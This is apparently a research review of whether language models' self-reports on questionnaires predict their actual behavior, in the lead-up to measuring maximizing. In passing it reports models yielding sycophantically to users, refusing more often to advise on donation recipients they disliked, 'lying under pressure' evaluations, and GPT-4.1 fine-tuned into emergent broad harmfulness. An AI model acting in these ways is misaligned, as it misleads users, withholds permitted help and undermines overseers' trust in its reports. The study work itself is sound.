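A model with a high rationality score may not also say that it searches widely. People who score high on Turner and colleagues' search scale do tend to report an analytical decision style, which is some reason to expect a connection with maximizing. But that correlation describes differences between people, and the training that makes models differ needn't link searching widely to an analytical style in the same way.

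Each model answered each item only once, with the randomness set to zero, so the test doesn't show whether rewording the items would change the answers. All five models date from 2025. Their developers have since released newer ones, and changes in post-training can easily alter how a model describes itself.

A more recent study, *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), did repeat its questionnaire, which used scenarios to measure whether a model prefers to assert its own view or go along with others. Average scores over five runs ranged from 86.0 for GLM 4 to 94.6 for Kimi K2, while the standard deviation between runs of the same model was between 0.6 and 2.1. At least some models therefore differ consistently in how they answer questions about decisions, although GPT 3.5 and GPT 4.1, released more than two years apart, had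 the same average. Scores on a maximization scale might be just as stable, but a model could get the same score each time by disagreeing with the items about radios, clothes and gifts.

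## Do language models' answers to general questionnaires predict their behavior?

Since 2025, several teams have given language models questionnaires about their personality, values or habits and then recorded how the same models act. The answers have usually predicted behavior poorly. None of these studies measured maximizing, but they are the best available indication of how well a maximization scale would predict behavior, because such a scale uses the same kind of item and also depends on models describing themselves accurately.

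### Choosing between models and predicting one model

A company choosing between models may want to know which one searches most thoroughly, while a company already using a model may want to know when it will search thoroughly and when it will stop early. A questionnaire could predict one of these without predicting the other. In the invented example below, two models rate how widely they search on a scale from 1 to 7, and a researcher counts the pages each one opens.

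| | Flights: self-rating | Flights: pages opened | Hotels: self-rating | Hotels: pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Model A rates itself higher than Model B and opens more pages in both tasks, so the ratings predict which model searches more. But each model rates itself as searching more widely for flights than for hotels, when it actually searches more widely for hotels, so the ratings give the wrong answer about which task it will be more thorough in.

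Psychologists who validate a scale usually compare people with each other, as Rim and colleagues did with their card game. Some researchers compare language models with each other in the same way, but others compare a single model's answers and behavior across runs, traits or situations.

### Personality questionnaires and laboratory tasks

Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (self-control and pursuing goals). In separate sessions, the models did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In the risk-taking task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. In the social bias task, it matched words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different groups. The honesty task compared the model's confidence in its factual answers with its accuracy, and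 with its confidence when it reviewed those answers. In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so the answers were sometimes related to the behavior. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction psychologists find in people (extraverts take more risks, for example), which is about what coin flips would give. If researchers can't predict the direction of a link, they have to measure the behavior to learn what a score means, so the questionnaire saves them no work.

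The largest models did better. Links between their questionnaire answers and behavior ran in the human direction 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the Qwen3-235B result was clearly above chance. With 12 models, at least one would appear to beat chance by luck about a quarter of the time. But luck may not fully explain the result, because Kocielnik and colleagues again found a Qwen model of this size among the most consistent when they used a different questionnaire and left the model's answers in view.

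The study's design may partly explain the weak overall result. When Han and colleagues analyzed a single model, they compared runs that differed only in the system prompt, temperature and random seed. Post-training had made most questionnaire scores more stable across such runs. The differences that remain among such similar answers are mostly noise, so a model could describe itself accurately and still fail this test.

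Han and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by creating large differences on purpose. They used persona prompts to make models agreeable, then tested whether self-reports or sycophancy could predict which models had received such a prompt. Self-reports predicted this well. In a typical analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Sycophancy did rise detectably with one of the three versions of the persona prompt, but only slightly.

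Similarly, models given a persona with strong self-regulation described themselves as more self-regulated but took about as many risks as before. A persona that never settles might likewise raise a model's maximization score without making it search longer.

### Questions written for models

One explanation for these results is that human traits don't fit language models. Extraversion describes differences between people, and there is no reason to expect models to differ in the same way. Contreras tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) by writing 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. A typical item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

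Models rated their agreement with 240 of these items on a five-point scale, and about half of those were worded in reverse. The other 60 described a user's request and offered four possible replies. Contreras also avoided words such as "always" and "never" because they tend to produce the same answer from every model. By that standard, "I never settle for second best" is a poor item for comparing models.

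Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the agreement items produced five groups, and Contreras kept the 100 items that fit them best:

- **responsiveness**, or adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- **deference**, or staying within the request and withholding judgment
- **guardedness**, or caution and readiness to refuse
- **boldness**, or originality and willingness to give opinions
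- **verbosity**, or adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help.

All five scales were consistent. Alpha was at least .93, and models' scores in the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or higher with their scores in the other 15.

To measure behavior, Contreras sent each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Three AI judges rated all the replies on the five tendencies, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies. The table shows how the scores correlate across the models.

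| Tendency | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges' ratings | People's and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched people's ratings. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, which people rated more consistently than any other tendency. A perfect questionnaire could have correlated with their ratings at about .78, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself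 a little below average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

The correlation of .40 for verbosity looks better, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words in the replies (r = .12). This is discouraging for maximization scales, because one might expect models to be best at describing behavior that is easy to count, such as writing long replies or opening many search results.

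The average correlation of .09 isn't far below what psychologists see in people, where a broad trait rarely correlates above about .20 with a particular behavior. But the comparison makes the models look more predictable than they are, because Contreras wrote items about specific habits and averaged each model's behavior over many replies, and both steps should make prediction easier.

There are reasons not to treat the result as final. Each behavior score averages replies to all 20 requests, although only four were meant to bring out the tendency in question. A cautious model has little chance to show its caution, for example, when a user asks for a restaurant recommendation. When Contreras used only the four relevant requests, the average correlation was still close to zero (.01), but those scores were based on very few ratings. The models may also have been too similar in deference to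 compare, since all averaged below 2 on the five-point scale.

The format of the questions also mattered. Across models, scores from the agreement items and the scenario items for the same tendency had an average correlation of −.07. A model that agreed more than others with statements about hedging, for example, was no more likely than others to choose the hedging reply. Each tendency had only five scenario items, so these scores may be noisy, but any real relationship should have produced at least a small positive correlation. Students were more consistent in Diab and colleagues' study of maximizing, where their answers to agreement items and imagined shopping dilemmas correlated modestly.

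Checking a questionnaire against AI judges' ratings may be misleading. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings, so a researcher who relied on the AI judges would have concluded that the scale works. The difference is only just significant (p = .04), so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, a researcher testing a maximization scale would do better to count the options a model examines than to ask another model to rate its thoroughness.

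### Statements matched to situations

The studies so far tested whether a questionnaire about general tendencies predicts behavior in situations that its items don't mention. In the Google-led study *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead built the situations from the questionnaire items. They started with 260 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that an assistant couldn't act on, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rewrote the remaining 161 as statements about the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became one about recommending that users do so.

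For each statement, the researchers had a model write 16 short requests for advice in which the user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every request and rejected 8%. When the researchers secretly paired requests with the wrong statements, the reviewers rejected 87%, so they were evidently checking the match. For each request, ten other people chose the action they thought was better.

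The researchers then asked 25 models to rate the statements and, separately, to answer the requests. They focused on requests where less than 70% of people chose the same action, because when nearly everyone agrees, a model may give the accepted answer whatever its own tendency. Although the statements closely matched the situations, the models' self-ratings often failed to predict how they ranked on a trait in their answers. The relationship was even weaker when the researchers included all the requests.

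Each model answered each request 20 times and usually recommended the same action more than 90% of the time, even when people were evenly divided. The models therefore had stable preferences in these situations, so random behavior doesn't explain the weak match between their self-ratings and their recommendations.

Impulsiveness is the trait in this study most closely related to maximizing, since an impulsive chooser tends to stop searching early. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two numbers are on different scales. The requests in this comparison divided people, so even a typical person would choose the impulsive action in a fair share of them. A model that recommends it 55% of the time might be only slightly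 more impulsive than the people in the study. The self-ratings' failure to rank the models correctly is stronger evidence against them, because it doesn't depend on how tempting the researchers made the impulsive option.

### Overstating a trait and misranking the models

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) gave 24 models a 15-item altruism scale and 17 dilemmas with a selfish and an unselfish option, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbor move. On average, the models rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum score but chose the unselfish option only 65.6% of the time. Three-quarters of the models overstated their altruism by more than five percentage points.

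If every model overstated its altruism by 12 points, the questionnaire would predict behavior very well, because anyone could subtract 12 from the score. The size of the gap also depends on which dilemmas the researcher picks. One dilemma asks whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a model that prefers to wait may be sensible rather than selfish. With easier dilemmas, the same models might have appeared to understate their altruism.

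Across the models, the correlation between self-reported and observed altruism was .36, which was not statistically significant (p = .08), and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −.04 to .66. Grok 4 Fast's self-reported altruism was 89%, but it chose the unselfish option 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's self-reported altruism was lower (81%), but it chose the unselfish option more often than any other model (85%). The test of behavior was short, with each dilemma worth about six points of a model's score. Because the standard deviation between models was only 8.8 points, a different answer to one or two dilemmas could change a model's rank considerably. Andric's data are compatible both with a questionnaire that doesn't predict behavior and with one that predicts it about as well as the best human scales do.

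In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behavior in everyday tasks. They looked for gender stereotypes in reference letters the models wrote, and checked whether the models recommended better-off neighborhoods to white users than to Black users. The correlations between scores and behavior were at best weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, meaning that models with less biased scores tended to behave in more biased ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but often used words like "warm" in reference letters for women.

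These questionnaires had passed a usual check of construct validity, since models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (r = .47), as people do. A correlation between maximization and perfectionism scores across models would likewise be weak evidence that the maximization scale predicts the models' behavior.

Jung and colleagues suggest that an openly sexist statement may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Maximizing is a less sensitive topic, so a maximization scale may have less of this problem, but a model may still recognize which answer sounds better.

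In the racism results, the larger models within a family tended to score lower on the questionnaire but behave worse in the task. Size could produce this negative correlation between scores and behavior even if neither affects the other. A similar confound could make a maximizing questionnaire look better than it is. Newer models might both describe themselves as more thorough and search more thoroughly, because companies have improved their training in several ways at once. Both the questionnaire and the release date would then predict which model searches more.

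### Predicting one model across traits and situations

Comparing a model's questionnaire answers with its own behavior avoids the differences in size, developer and age that complicate comparisons between models. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the values and traits a model rates highest are also the most prominent in its replies to everyday queries. They used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, which showed, for example, which replies appealed to people who value benevolence. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight models was to produce each reply, and used these probabilities to rank the model's values and traits.

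The questionnaire ranking and the reply ranking had an average correlation of .31 for ten values and .26 for the Big Five. Two versions of the same questionnaire agreed much better, at .74 for values and .77 for the Big Five. The models therefore answered questionnaires fairly consistently, but their questionnaire profiles didn't match their replies well.

The results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. For the Big Five, correlations ranged from −.50 to .90, but with only five traits to rank, two random rankings reach a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative, about 45% of the time. Qwen3-235B, which had also done best in Han and colleagues' study, had the .90 correlation, but this fell to .05 with a shorter version of the Big Five questionnaire. Qwen2.5-72B was more consistent, with correlations from .64 to .90 on all four questionnaires.

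Song and colleagues also examined why models answer questionnaires so consistently. The models could usually identify the trait a questionnaire item was about, but hardly ever the trait expressed in a reply to an everyday query. The researchers then made the items less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have run out of things to say. Afterward, the trait an item belonged to explained 24% of the variation in a model's Big Five answers, down from 49%. For values, the drop from 53% to 43% was not statistically significant. A high alpha may therefore partly result from a model identifying what the items have in common. A maximization scale could have the same problem, since "I never settle" is about as obvious as "is talkative."

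Persona prompts again changed the models' questionnaire answers more than their behavior. When models answered as, say, an older or a right-wing person, their questionnaire values mostly shifted in the same direction as those of real people in that group, but the values in their replies did not.

The questionnaires worked better for people than for models in this study, since people's profiles predicted which replies they identified with. However, identifying with a reply is another self-report, not behavior. The measure for models is also limited, because it shows how likely a model is to produce replies that the researchers supplied, and the model might normally write something quite different.

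Taubenfeld and colleagues' data allow a similar test of whether models' free-form advice more often follows the statements they agree with more strongly, comparing statements about the same trait, such as empathy. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits the more strongly endorsed statements tended to have less support in the model's advice. The researchers interpret these negative trends as a sign that the ratings have no dependable relationship with behavior, rather than as evidence that models reliably do the opposite of what they say.

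Agreement scales may be too vague, and a model might predict its behavior better if researchers asked for a forecast. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine behavioral evaluations covering topics such as sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure. For each academic subject in the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, then asked the model to forecast that rate. Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, so its forecasts could not show where it gives in most.

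Across all the evaluations, models' forecasts from a description of the situation correlated with their behavior at only .04. The correlation rose to .24 when the models were given the exact questions, but it was .28 when Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own forecasts did, with a correlation of .35. The largest models were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones, which is a reason for caution about the better results for large models in Han and colleagues' study.

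So even a correct forecast may not depend on information specific to that model. If a model answers that it compares more options for expensive purchases than for cheap ones, the answer may be right because assistants in general do so. That would be enough to predict the model's behavior, though asking a different model might work just as well. It wouldn't show how the model differs from others.

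### Advice, imagined choices and real work

Much of the behavior measured in these studies is itself verbal. Andric asked models to imagine advising a friend, and Taubenfeld and colleagues required them to recommend one of two actions in no more than two sentences, because most models otherwise tended to say that both were reasonable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) argues that most research on models' preferences records only what models say they would prefer, in answers that have no consequences. In that study, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose.

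This difference could matter for a test of maximizing. A model that advises someone to see more apartments before signing a lease leaves the extra searching to the user. If the model does the search itself, each additional option takes more computation and may delay the answer, and its training may have taught it to finish quickly. Its advice about apartments could therefore match its questionnaire answers even if its own searches did not.

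## Under what conditions do a model's self-reports predict what it does?

A model's self-reports predict its behavior best when the questions name the behavior and the answers are still in the conversation while the model acts. They sometimes also predict behavior in a separate conversation, mostly when the model rates particular tasks or options, or when researchers have trained it to have a strong tendency. None of the studies below measured maximizing. The closest task was a card game in which the model decides when to stop.

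### Questions that name the behavior

Han and colleagues may have found weak results because models don't act on what they say about themselves, or because the Big Five traits are too broad to predict a single task. Kocielnik and colleagues tested the second explanation by comparing the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. According to this theory, people tend to do what they intend, and their intentions depend on whether they think the action is a good idea, whether they feel that others expect it, and whether they believe they can do it. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about .47, well above the usual range for broad traits.

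Items based on the theory name an action, its target, its context and its time. In one, the model rates from 1 to 7 whether it intends to follow "a loss-averse strategy" consistently in a card game over the next 20 rounds. A typical Big Five item, "I see myself as someone who worries a lot," is a much less direct guide to how the model will play, because a worrier might play cautiously but might also play recklessly and worry afterward.

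The researchers gave both questionnaires to 11 models and measured the models' behavior on four tasks like those in Han and colleagues' study. They ran some tests in the same session, with the questionnaire still visible to the model during the task, and others in separate sessions. To make each model's answers vary, they either changed the temperature, random seed and system prompt or gave the model one of 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower. They never told a model to act in line with its answers.

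Each specific questionnaire came in two versions about different strategies, such as a loss-averse and a gain-seeking strategy for the card game. The researchers then scored how closely the model's behavior matched the strategy in the questionnaire. The correlations compare runs of the same model, so a positive correlation means that the model followed a strategy more closely in runs where it had endorsed that strategy more strongly. The table shows averages over the models.

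| Task | Specific items, same session | Specific items, separate sessions | Specific items, separate sessions, personas | Best Big Five trait, same session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking (card game) | .22 | .12 | .10 | .06 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 | .06 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .38 | .07 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 | −.03 |

In the same session, the specific items correlated with behavior on the first three tasks at .40 on average, about as well as in people. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, only three were statistically significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

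Implicit bias is different because the task measures associations that people can't easily control, so Kocielnik and colleagues didn't expect intentions to predict it well. Models tended to endorse unbiased categorization and then give stereotyped answers whichever version of the questionnaire they had seen, so their behavior matched the less-endorsed strategy. The negative correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that stronger intentions made models more biased.

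### Was breadth the problem?

The specific items had an advantage in this comparison apart from their wording. They came in two versions that recommended different behavior, which created large differences that the correlation could reflect, while the Big Five questionnaire was the same every time. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the comparison is uneven but consider the link to a particular behavior part of what they were testing.

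The Big Five scores also could hardly have predicted anything in the main comparison, because the differences in scores between runs were almost entirely noise. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the same settings in another session, the two sets of trait scores correlated at only .01 to .10. Han and colleagues' design had the same problem.

Personas made one trait, openness, much more repeatable (.61). Its correlation with risk-taking in the same-session card game then rose from .06 to .21, while the specific intention items correlated with risk-taking at .13. This is one result among several, and the increase could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to conclude that broad items fail whenever respondents really differ.

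Comparisons between models give a similar hint. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards on average, with a standardized coefficient of .63 across the 11 models. Another of the eight comparisons was significant, but in the wrong direction. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports may be useful for choosing between models even where they don't track changes within one model. Eleven models are too few to establish this, and Contreras found little agreement between self-reports and people's ratings across 25 models.

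### Deciding how many cards to turn over

The card game is the task most like deciding when to stop searching. In each of 20 rounds, the model is told how many points each good card earns, how many bad cards the deck contains and the penalty for turning one over. It then chooses how many of the 32 cards to turn over. A single bad card cancels the round's gains and subtracts the penalty.

In one round, good cards earn 15 points, the penalty is 75 and there are two bad cards. If the model turns over k cards, the chance of avoiding both bad ones is

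P = (32 − k)(31 − k) / (32 × 31)

and the expected score is 15kP − 75(1 − P). Seven cards give the highest expected score, about 34 points. Nineteen cards would lose about 18 points on average. With the payoffs the researchers used, the best number is never above 15, so turning over more cards isn't the same as maximizing in the economist's sense.

The game also differs from a search because the model chooses how many cards to turn over at the start of each round, so it never sees a card and then decides whether to continue. Its reason to stop is that the next card might be bad, whereas a satisficer stops because the current option is good enough. A model could be very cautious with cards and still read 50 hotel listings before recommending one.

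The correlation between intentions and play in the same session averaged .22 but varied widely between models. It was .78 for Claude Haiku 4.5, .53 for Qwen3-235B, .50 for Mistral Large and .29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the other seven models, it ranged from −.21 to .17, and none of these correlations was significant.

In the card game, intentions and play varied together even within each version of the questionnaire, and in that respect it gave better evidence than the tasks with higher correlations. When Kocielnik and colleagues matched pairs of runs that differed only in the strategy named, the difference in stated intention correlated at .46 with the difference in cards turned over. On the other three tasks, the runs mostly fell into two clusters, one for each version, so the correlation came from the gap between the clusters, and a slightly stronger intention didn't predict slightly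 different behavior.

The correlation was .12 when the questionnaire was in a separate session. The drop from .22 was not statistically significant, so it isn't clear that separating the sessions made a difference in this task. Noise may also have kept both figures low. Models' answers about the card game correlated at only .23 between the two kinds of session, and their play at .41. By the formula for unreliable measures, even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about .31. This estimate is rough because the questionnaire changed how the models played, but it suggests that .12 may understate the true relationship.

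### A common cause, or an answer that primes the act

A model's answers could match its behavior because both come from the same source, which Kocielnik and colleagues call a common cause. For example, training might have made a model cautious, so that it both reports caution and turns over few cards. The alternative is priming, in which the model acts on an idea introduced by the questionnaire. For example, a model may play cautiously because it has just rated statements about a cautious strategy.

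When the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations, priming should not produce a correlation, because the model can no longer see the questionnaire, but a common cause still should, because the model is the same in both. Separating the conversations eliminated the correlation for sycophancy (from .47 to −.07) but left most of the correlation for honesty (from .67 to .53).

The table shows how strong the priming was by comparing the models' average behavior with and without a questionnaire earlier in the conversation.

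| Questionnaire before the task | Cards turned over, out of 32 | How often the model gave in to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 55% |
| Specific items on caution or independent judgment | 8.1 | 0% |
| Specific items on seeking gains or deferring when unsure | 18.9 | 43% |
| Big Five | 13.2 | 17% |

Asking the models questions about independent judgment eliminated their sycophancy, although nobody had asked them to follow that strategy. A safety test that put the questions and the dilemmas in one conversation would have greatly understated how sycophantic the models were without the questions.

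The Big Five questionnaire changed what the models did on both tasks, even though it mentions neither cards nor moral dilemmas. After answering it, they turned over almost 50% more cards than they did without a questionnaire. A maximization scale could plausibly have a similar effect. A model that has just rated 13 statements about alternatives and high standards might open more search results than usual, so the researcher would be measuring the scale's effect as well as the model's own habit.

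This design doesn't show whether the questions or the model's own answers do the priming, because both are in its context. The questions may also influence the answers, since a model inclined to agree with its user might endorse whatever strategy an item names. In that case, the questionnaire's wording would drive both the self-report and the behavior.

The two versions of the questionnaire also shifted answers and behavior by different amounts. For sycophancy, behavior shifted about eight times as much as answers, measured in standard deviations. For implicit bias, answers shifted about four times as much as behavior. The more behavior shifted relative to answers, the weaker the correlation between them was in separate sessions. This fits the priming explanation, but with only four tasks, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24.

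A correlation in separate sessions also doesn't prove that models in general have stable tendencies they can report. The result for honesty came mainly from Llama 3.3 70B (.97), Qwen3-235B (.95) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (.86), while seven of the 11 models had correlations of .15 or less. Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive average correlation in separate sessions. Qwen3-235B's average was unusually high in the same session (.72) but fell to −.14 in separate sessions, so it was among the models that depended most on having the questionnaire in view.

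Personas made the specific self-reports more repeatable, raising the correlation between sessions from .53 to .67 for intention items, but they didn't restore the lost correlations with behavior. None of the nine models without a clearly positive correlation gained one, and the correlation for honesty fell further, to .38.

### Ratings that predicted later choices

Some self-reports predict choices in separate conversations. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The tasks ranged from planning a vacation to counting to a billion. The ratings were repeatable. When a model rated the same tasks twice, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of .88.

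In independent sessions, the researchers gave the models each pair of tasks twice and told them to pick one and do it. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher, on average, than the one it turned down. When it switched, its ratings of the two tasks didn't differ significantly. The model couldn't see its earlier ratings while choosing, so those ratings can't have primed its choices.

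The ratings still predicted individual choices only loosely. Based on the smallest published coefficient, a model would pick a task rated 12 points higher about 55% of the time and one rated 50 points higher about 69% of the time. The researchers also stopped each model before it began the task it had chosen, so it never had to do the work, though it had reason to expect that it would.

The ratings correlated at .33 with the quality of the models' work in separate runs, as judged by another language model, and at .18 with the length of their replies. Both figures are hard to interpret because the tasks differed so much. A vacation plan calls for a longer and better answer than a request a model can't fulfill, however motivated the model is. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings, so the models may mostly have been reporting which kinds of work assistants do readily.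 Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's forecasts predicted other models' behavior as well as its own, but Nahum and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of ratings and choices.

A UK AI Security Institute study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found a much closer match. Five models said which they preferred in every pairing of 72 possible donation recipients and, in separate queries, which recipient a user should donate to. The two rankings correlated at .94 to .98. Preferences also predicted how the models would divide $100,000 between 36 of the recipients (.80 to .91).

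These correlations are so high partly because the questions are so similar. A model that prefers one charity to another only has to give the same answer again when a user asks for advice. To discourage refusals, the researchers also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have invited them to use their own preferences.

Refusals are more convincing evidence because a refusal doesn't repeat the stated preference. When Slama and colleagues removed the prompts that discouraged refusing, all five models refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less (correlations from .57 to .83), even though nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

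The relationship largely disappeared when the models answered reading questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed some sign of the reverse, and two showed no relationship. For the model with the strongest effect, preference and accuracy correlated at .64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

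A study of maximizing could have the same problem. If one model always opened 20 pages and another always opened 21, a questionnaire could rank them perfectly and still not be useful to a user. Researchers therefore need to report how much behavior changes with the score, as well as the correlation.

The institute also tested the models on longer tasks that required tools, including 53 general research problems and 16 hacking challenges. None of the models did significantly better for its five favorite recipients than for its five least favorite. The researchers warn that they could have missed a small effect. They also suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh a model's preferences when it is working for a user, which would explain why preferences affected advice more than performance.

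Two other studies compare models' preferences with what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings based on seven models' choices predicted further choices of the same kind with 94.4% average accuracy, but the paper reports a gap between the rankings and the models' behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences expressed outside a set of games to predict the outcomes of the games' final rounds. Predictions and results differed most consistently in how much money the model itself earned, the outcome closest to what economists usually mean by maximizing.

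### Models trained to have a tendency

Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) lets researchers give a model a tendency and then ask the model about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. According to a summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained this way described its predisposition in lottery choices as "risk-seeking." The training examples showed risky choices but didn't call the model risk-seeking, so it wasn't repeating a description from them.

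The model could give this answer without inspecting itself, because training on risky choices may have changed its self-description directly, along with its behavior. The answer would still be informative, since the training would be a common cause of both. A follow-up experiment described in the same summary made models risk-seeking with only a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, and their self-reports changed as well. The summary presents this as evidence for a kind of introspection, but the result also fits a simpler explanation in which the adjustment pushes both choices and descriptions toward risk.

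Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more precise than a general tendency. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary decision-makers. One of them was Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each decision-maker gave random weights from −100 to 100 to five features of the options, and chose the option with the higher total:

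score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ describe the option and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 60 and high ceilings a weight of −20. If one condo scores 0.8 for light and 0.5 for ceiling height, those features add 48 − 10 = 38 points. Another with scores of 0.5 and 0.1 gets 30 − 2 = 28, so Macbeth prefers the first condo if the other features are equal.

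The models learned to choose between options such as condos by giving each feature a particular weight, although their training never stated the weights. In fresh conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, without this training, reported weights that hardly correlated with the trained models' choices (.10 and −.01), so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

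Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested them on the rest. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The training also raised the correlations for new characters, whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. This shows that a model can describe how it makes a particular kind of choice without seeing the choices, but it isn't direct evidence about an assistant's own habits, because the models were answering for characters throughout.

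In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful and then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than both the original model and the repaired versions did.

These studies created large differences on purpose, and large differences are easier to detect from self-reports. A maximization scale might likewise distinguish an ordinary assistant from one trained on thousands of exhaustive searches, but that wouldn't show that it can rank two ordinary assistants whose search habits differ only slightly.

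Training a model to describe itself is not a simple way to make its answers more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior, and the models became better at predicting the behavior in the records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement didn't extend broadly to other behaviors or kinds of question. Showing a model its record without training it raised the correlation between its predictions and its behavior from .04 to .19, but a different model shown the same record predicted that behavior better (.28).

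### What this means for maximization items

Most maximization items are no more specific than Big Five items. "I never settle for second best" doesn't specify what the respondent is choosing, what they do instead of settling, or when. The item about car radios includes an action and a setting, but neither applies to a language model. If the Big Five failed in Kocielnik and colleagues' study because its items are broad, we should expect a maximization scale to predict little about behavior on any single task. Contreras's results suggest that averaging behavior over many tasks may not help much.

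A specific questionnaire item might read, "When I book the flight in this task, I intend to keep comparing fares after I find one within the user's budget." It names the choice and, unlike a statement about high standards, describes what separates a maximizer from a satisficer. A researcher can check the answer by counting the fares the model examines after the first one within budget.

An item about one specific task no longer measures a general trait. A model might compare every flight but settle for the first piece of code that works, just as people maximize in some areas of life and not in others. A researcher would need separate items for flights, code and every other task, and would have to check each set against behavior. At some point, observing how the model searches would be easier than writing and checking more items.

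Specific items are also more likely to prime the model. A model that has just said it intends to keep comparing fares may do so because the item gave it the idea. To learn how long the model searches without that hint, a researcher has to ask the questions in a separate conversation. In the card game, the correlation was only .12 when the questions were asked separately.

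## Why can a model say one thing about maximizing and do another?

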